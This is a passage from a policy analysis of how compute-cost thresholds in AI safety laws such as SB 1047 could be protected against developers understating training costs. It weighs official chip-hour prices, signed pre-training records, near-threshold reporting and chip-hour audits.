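Tax authorities can tolerate these delays because a company that loses pays the missing tax with interest, as Coca-Cola did. A regulator that won its case three years after a training run could fine the developer, but the model might have been in use all that time without the safety plan the law required.

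## Safeguards for a threshold that depends on a compute price

A developer near a cost-based threshold can lower its calculated compute cost by assigning a low value to its own hardware, accepting a discount that it repays in some other way, or choosing a low price benchmark. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act mostly prevented the first two by pricing compute at market rates, but not the third. Legislators who want to keep a test that combines a $100 million cost condition with a 10^26-operation condition could add several safeguards.

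### An official price per chip-hour

The most direct safeguard is for a public body to publish an official price for an H100-hour. The statute would then define a model's compute cost as the chip-hours its training needs multiplied by the official price in force on the day training starts. It would also have to specify what the price covers, such as an H100 in a cluster of at least 1,000, rented for a year in the United States.

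Private publishers already make such choices. CF Benchmarks' draft index prices a single H100 rented on demand. On 1 December 2026, S&P Global's energy division, best known for its Platts oil and gas prices, launched 16 daily price assessments for compute. They cover four Nvidia chips, rented on demand and on interruptible terms (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*).

An official price would currently matter most to developers that train in 8-bit arithmetic. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The 8-bit version of the base run costs $96 million at the first price and $124 million at the second.

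The official price would work badly as a safe harbour, which protects any developer that uses it but allows others to argue for a different figure. If the official price were $1.70, a developer paying $2.20 would adopt it, while a developer paying $1.35 would defend its own price. The official price would therefore limit how high reported prices could go, but not how low.

A compulsory price closes all three routes, because the developer's accounts, contracts and preferred index no longer affect the calculation. Its main drawback is the work of collecting prices from sellers. It would also overstate what a developer spent if it found a bargain, but this matters less here than in tax.

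A more serious objection is that lobbying would shift to the agency. Cutting the official price from $2.90 to $2.80 would lower the calculated cost of the 8-bit run from $102 million to $98 million. Writing the formula into the statute would give lobbyists less to influence at the agency and make any change to the formula public.

### Keeping the price current

CF Benchmarks' draft index doesn't average prices over time, so that traders can rely on each hourly value. A law needs more protection from a few hours of low quotes. In the earlier example, one provider's price cuts pushed the index from $3.00 to $2.55. If the dip lasted a day, a 90-day average would fall by only half a cent, and the cost of the 8-bit run by about $175,000.

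A long average lags behind rents during a shortage, though. Suppose B200 rents had stayed at $2.31 until early March 2026 and then risen steadily to $4.95 over six weeks. At the end of the rise, the 90-day average would have been $2.93, putting the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $90 million. At the $4.95 rent, the same run would have cost $153 million. A 30-day average would have been about $4.01, putting the cost at $124 million.

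The agency could publish the higher of the two averages each month as the official price. A brief dip in rents would barely lower that price, and a shortage would raise it within weeks. When rents fell, the official price would stay too high for a few months, so most of its errors would bring extra training runs under the law.

Monthly updates would be impossible if each one needed a new regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that US federal agencies usually have to invite and answer public comments before they change a rule, which takes several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several more months. Congress can waive these steps, and could avoid most of the problem by writing the formula into the statute and leaving the agency to collect data and do the arithmetic. It should also give the agency explicit power to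 define the formula's terms, since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

The same paper describes how US export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit in the 1990s, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A formula tied to the H100 would become obsolete in the same way. The statute could instead require the agency to use whichever chip had the most reported rental hours in the previous year.

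An agency might also stop publishing the price. CF Benchmarks' draft repeats the last value whenever fewer than five providers qualify, which is mostly harmless for an hour but would do a lot of harm over a year. A statute could suspend the price condition after six months without an update, so that coverage would depend only on the operations count.

Developers would still want to know the official price well before they start training. CME Group's proposed futures would cover each of the next 36 months, so their prices could serve as a forecast if the CFTC approves the contracts.

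### Taking the higher of actual and imputed cost

Under this rule, a run's compute cost would be either the market price of its chip-hours or the value of everything the developer gave for them, including shares, whichever is greater. Cheap hardware and hidden discounts would no longer help a developer, because the cost counted could never fall below the market price. Developers could still choose which benchmark to use for the market price unless there were an official one.

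The rule is attractive because a developer's actual cost can correct for an official price that is too low. In the B200 example, a developer that rented at $4.95 would have an actual cost of $153 million even if the official price were still $2.93.

It would also bring back most of the valuation problems that an imputed cost avoids. Whenever the market figure was below the threshold, the regulator would have to value warrants, credits and promises of exclusivity. For developers that own their chips, the regulator would have to examine the chips' useful lives and idle time.

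Identical runs could also fall on different sides of the threshold. Suppose the official price is $1.38, which puts the base run at $97 million. A developer that owns its chips and assumes a six-year life has an actual cost of $74 million and is exempt, while one that pays $91 million in cash and $35 million in warrants has an actual cost of $126 million and is covered. Defenders of the higher-of rule could answer that a safety law should prefer to cover too many models. But taking the higher of two price averages corrects a lagging price for owners and renters alike, and nobody has to value shares. The higher-of rule makes most sense where no agency publishes an official price.

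### A fixed method for developers that depart from the official price

A court may be more likely to uphold an official price if developers can apply for a different one. The statute could require them to apply before training and could specify the method for calculating the price. For instance, the price might be the median in all contracts in the agency's files that unrelated sellers signed in the last 90 days for at least 1,000 of the same chip.

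This would stop the developer from choosing the comparables and the date, which would prevent most manipulation of the benchmark. Discounts could still distort the median if the contracts in the files hid payments in shares. The agency would also have to judge whether contracts were comparable, which takes tax authorities years.

Only developers who expect the method to give a price below the official one would apply to use it. The statute could reduce that advantage by requiring each applicant to use the method for all its runs over three years, including runs for which the method gives a higher price.

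The method must also fix the number of chip-hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, assuming H100s at $1.80 an hour. At the same hourly price, the base run costs $126 million. The $70 million figure is right only if the chips reach about 72% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 36% in 8-bit. If the method counted every chip-hour the developer reserves for the run, idle or busy, it would not have to assume a utilisation rate.

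Which stages of training to count is also unsettled. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that estimates typically include only the final run of pre-training, the long general stage. Heim and Koessler recommend counting nothing after pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to a model's compute and, with one exception, no more than about 14%. An extra 14% could still push a model near a threshold over it. On the base run, it would be 9.8 million chip-hours, or $27 million at $2.74 an hour.

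### A signed record before training

Before a run begins, the developer would file a dated form listing its chips, their locations, the planned chip-hours and operations, and its suppliers. A senior officer would sign it, and knowingly signing false figures would be an offence.

The form would add little work because, as Heim and Koessler point out, companies already estimate their compute carefully to plan budgets. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's 10^25-operation threshold, or of learning that it will.

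A signed record prevents a developer from changing its start date or benchmark after seeing how prices move, but it doesn't prevent the developer from choosing a low value beforehand. Chilean consultants found internal prices easy to justify when companies planned their reasons in advance. If the price were compulsory, however, the form would mostly contain facts such as the number of chips, which are much riskier to misstate than an opinion about the market.

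If a developer expected to use more hours than planned, it would have to amend the record, and the law's duties would begin as soon as the new total exceeded the threshold.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would require a more detailed report that auditors could check. For each activity, such as preparing data or fine-tuning, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation and give the resulting cost and compute. The developer would also justify any estimates and exemptions.

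Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates when exact figures are impractical to obtain, such as when a developer uses another company's model and can't see how much compute each answer takes. They suggest that regulators publish accepted methods and tolerable margins of error. Lawmakers would also have to decide how those margins apply near a threshold. If the threshold were $100 million and the law tolerated errors of 5%, a developer whose best estimate was $103 million could report $98 million. The law could prevent this by treating every run within 5% of the threshold as over it.

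Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that developers do only to reduce risks to society. This is better than the FRONTIER Act, which counts safety testing towards a developer's spending. But it gives a developer with a $103 million run a reason to classify $4 million of fine-tuning as pure safety work. They acknowledge that safety work is hard to separate from other development, and they rely on auditable justifications to limit abuse.

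### Reporting runs near the line

Under SB 1047, a developer that valued its run at $98 million would not have had to tell anyone. A reporting duty would fix this by requiring developers to submit their signed records even when they consider themselves exempt.

The trigger should be a number of operations, since a developer could also understate its costs to stay below a dollar trigger. It might be 5 × 10^25, half the main operations threshold. At $2.74 an hour, a run of that size costs $48 million in 8-bit arithmetic and $96 million in 16-bit. A narrow dollar band, such as $90 million to $100 million, would miss too many runs. Using October's transaction price instead of its advertised price cuts a run's cost by 22%, enough to take a $115 million run below $90 million.

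Reporting closes none of the three routes, but it lets the regulator see when a developer has used one. However, more developers would have to file, including some whose models turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder measures of risk should trigger lighter duties justifies this, because a form that reuses the developer's own planning figures is a very light duty.

Developers could try to stay below any new trigger, but they would have much less reason to avoid this one, because crossing it would require a few days of paperwork instead of annual audits.

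### Rulings for unusual chips

For a chip with no rental market, the agency could publish a speed ratio, the number of H100-hours that equal one hour on that chip. If the ratio is three, the base run takes 23.4 million hours on the chip, which count as 70.2 million H100-hours and cost $192 million at $2.74 each. A developer or chipmaker could request a ratio before training. The agency would measure the chip's speed on a standard training job, and its ruling would apply for two years to everyone who used the chip.

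This prevents companies that design their own chips from using the owned-hardware route. For example, it would exclude the $83 million valuation of a run on Google's Ironwood, because that figure was based on a comparison of what the chips cost to own.

The agency would need engineers and access to the chips. Developers might also fear a long wait, because advance agreements in tax take more than three years. But a speed ratio is a far narrower question than a transfer price, and one ruling would cover every later run on the same chip. The statute could also set a 60-day limit, after which the ratio of the chips' published peak speeds would apply until the agency ruled. This default should only be temporary, because a company that keeps its chips in-house could understate their speed, while one that sells them has a reason to advertise it.

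### Counting affiliates and split projects together

A compulsory price removes the benefit of buying from a friendly supplier, so the law no longer needs to decide whether an investor such as Amazon is an affiliate for pricing purposes. Developers could still avoid the operations threshold by splitting the training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a partner continues with another 5 × 10^25. Each company stays below the threshold, but training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above it.

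Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer and count everything those companies did to produce the final system. That includes training a larger model whose outputs then train a smaller one. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the compute for DeepSeek-R1, from which it was partly distilled.

The proposal excludes the compute behind models and data that anyone can get free, because records of how others made them are often unreliable. A company could exploit this exclusion by publishing a half-trained model and then finishing it, so the proposal would still count the compute behind anything the developer itself released openly in, say, the six months before the project began.

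The rule requires regulators to read partnership contracts, and it must not treat every cloud company as a co-developer of its customers' models. Companies could also avoid it by cooperating informally or by waiting seven months. But informal partners can't enforce their bargain in court, and seven months is a long delay for a company competing at the frontier.

### Checking the chip-hours

Once the law fixes the price, developers near the threshold would gain most from understating their chip-hours. For rented chips, the cloud provider can confirm the number. Heim and Koessler note that providers can do this without seeing a model's design or training data.

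No independent bill exists when the developer owns the chips or rents them from an affiliate. The regulator could then require an inventory of the chips at each site, along with electricity records. The inventory sets an upper limit on chip-hours, which for 30,000 chips over 146 days is 105 million. Electricity records show roughly how much of that capacity the site used.

These records can't show how a site divided its time between training and serving customers. Forty million hours of training and 60 million of serving may use about as much electricity as 70 million of training and 30 million of serving. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would need the scheduling logs that record which job used which chips. It could then compare those logs with the developer's customer traffic.

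Electricity records are also too imprecise to settle a close case. A 10% error on the base run is 7 million chip-hours, worth $19 million at $2.74 an hour, so the records would not reveal that a developer had left out 5% of its hours.

Bills are easy to check, but inventories and logs are more sensitive. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing such information with regulators creates security risks. For example, a list of where a company keeps its chips could interest thieves and foreign governments. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the records on site and taking away only the totals.

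### Cost and compute as separate triggers

Casper and colleagues also recommend that a law's requirements apply when a project exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. A developer can spend heavily on human-written data, which takes almost no compute, or generate data by machine, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A project designed to stay below one threshold might therefore exceed the other. Each measure can also help when the other is unreliable. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute produced them, but it has a record of what it paid.

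Independent triggers would have changed SB 1047 more than any safeguard on prices. With an "or" instead of an "and" between its two thresholds, the bill would have covered the base run at any price, and none of the three routes would have helped the developer.

Price would still matter for some runs below 10^26 operations. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million buys 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer whose run falls between that figure and 10^26 would want a lower price. Counting the cost of expensive data would also require a broader dollar test than SB 1047's, which counted only compute.

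The drawback is that the rules would burden smaller developers as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If rents followed that trend, the base run's cost would fall from $192 million to $37 million after five years and $7 million after ten. Universities and small startups could then afford the run, and doing it would subject them to the duties that come with it. Rents rose in early 2026, so this could take longer.

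Casper and colleagues propose that officials revisit thresholds and accounting standards often, for example every quarter or every six months. Ordinary rulemaking is much slower than that. The EU has a useful backup in that a developer whose model crosses the EU's operations threshold can try to show that the model does not pose the risks the law targets, though small developers would still have to pay for the evidence.

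### Choosing a package

The table shows which routes each price safeguard closes.

| Safeguard | Owned hardware | Discounts | Benchmark choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official price as a safe harbour | No | No | Partly | Collecting prices |
| Compulsory official price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Collecting prices |
| Higher of actual and imputed cost | Yes | Yes | No | Valuing hardware, shares and credits |
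| Fixed method for departures | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Judging contracts |
| Signed record | No | No | Prevents later changes | A form for each run |
| Near-threshold reports | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | More developers file |
| Speed ratios | For unusual chips | No | Partly | Testing chips |
| Joint counting | No | No | No | Reading partnership contracts |
| Bills, inventories and power records | No | No | No | Handling sensitive records |

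A compulsory price does not protect the count of chip-hours, so it needs joint counting and the checks on records as well. The best package combines all three with signed records, near-threshold reports and speed ratios. It leaves out the higher-of rule and the right to depart from the official price, because both would bring back disputes over individual contracts.

Suppose the official price is $2.74 per chip-hour and two developers each plan the base run. The first owns 20,000 H100s and expects them to last six years. The run costs $74 million by its own accounts, but the regulator doesn't need to see them. The regulator multiplies the 70.2 million planned chip-hours listed in the record by the official price and gets $192 million, so the law applies before training starts. Later, the regulator compares the inventory and electricity records with the planned hours.

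The second developer rents its chips for $91 million and gives the supplier $35 million of warrants. Its record also lists 70.2 million chip-hours, which the supplier confirms. The regulator again calculates $192 million and covers the run without having to value the warrants.

| Run | Developer's own cost | Cost at the official price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, 16-bit | $74 million | $192 million | Covered |
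| Discounted contract, 16-bit | $126 million | $192 million | Covered |
| Owned chips, 8-bit | $37 million | $96 million | Exempt, but reported |
| Discounted contract, 8-bit | $81 million | $96 million | Exempt, but reported |

The two 8-bit runs need more attention because either would cross the threshold if it took 4% more chip-hours than planned. The regulator would know about both from their reports and could ask for monthly totals.

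If the official price fell to $1.38, all four runs would be exempt. Together, the safeguards treat developers who use the same amount of compute the same way, but they can't prevent cheap compute from exempting powerful models from the law.

### Confidential contracts and who would run the system

An official price based on advertised rates would miss the private contracts that make up most of the market by value. The CFTC has asked whether a futures contract should settle on a price when regulators can't observe or verify some of the data behind it. An AI law that relied on voluntary surveys would also depend on data that regulators couldn't fully check. Legislators could require large cloud companies to report each month their chip-hours and net revenue, including the value of any shares they received, much as drug makers report their sales to Medicare.

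Publishing an average can still reveal a seller's confidential price. If two sellers each supply half the market and the average is $2.00, a seller that charged $1.80 can work out that its rival charged $2.20. The agency could borrow two limits from CF Benchmarks' draft and publish a price only if it had at least five sellers, with none counting for more than 25%. There may not be five independent sellers of 20,000-chip clusters, in which case the official price would have to include smaller deals.

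Developers could not inspect the contracts behind the price. This is less unfair than the secret comparables that tax officials avoid, because all developers would face the same price and know it before training. An outside auditor with access to the contracts could also certify the price each month.

A state could run the system, but it might struggle to get records from companies elsewhere, and several states could publish different official prices. One federal price would be simpler. The Commerce Department would be a natural choice to publish it under the FRONTIER Act, though the office responsible would need its own funding. The CFTC knows more about price manipulation but has no role in AI safety.

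A law could also adopt a private price, such as S&P's. That would be quick and cheap, but S&P's assessments cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, while frontier developers mostly use long contracts. 吳 adds that cloud providers, businesses and traders still have to accept the assessments. Medicare's experience with published drug prices is another reason for caution. Still, requiring developers to use a private price would be better than letting each choose its own, as long as changes to the publisher's method applied only to later training runs.

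### Compared with dropping the price test

Even the best set of safeguards would do very little at current prices. At $2.74 an hour, every run above 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation costs far more than $100 million, so the price condition exempts none of them. In 8-bit, it exempts only runs between 1.00 and 1.04 × 10^26 operations. An agency would be collecting contracts, testing chips and publishing monthly prices to decide whether to exempt runs no more than 4% above 10^26 operations, a count it could already measure.

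The price condition would matter more if compute became much cheaper. At $1 an hour, for example, it would exempt 8-bit runs of up to 2.8 × 10^26 operations, whether a startup or a large company trained the model.

A revenue threshold such as SB 53's protects small developers more directly and uses a figure their accountants already produce. Dropping the price test would remove the need for an official price, speed ratios and confidential contracts. Signed records, near-threshold reports, joint counting and checks on chip-hours would still be worth keeping, because they also protect an operations count.

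The main loss would be coverage of well-funded labs with few sales. Under SB 1047, these labs would face all of the bill's duties for the base run, but under SB 53 they would face only the lighter ones. A company-wide spending test could cover them, and an official price would be more useful for that test. If an investor supplied 200 million H100-hours at $1.30 an hour, the lab would count $260 million towards the test. At the official price of $2.74, it would count $548 million.
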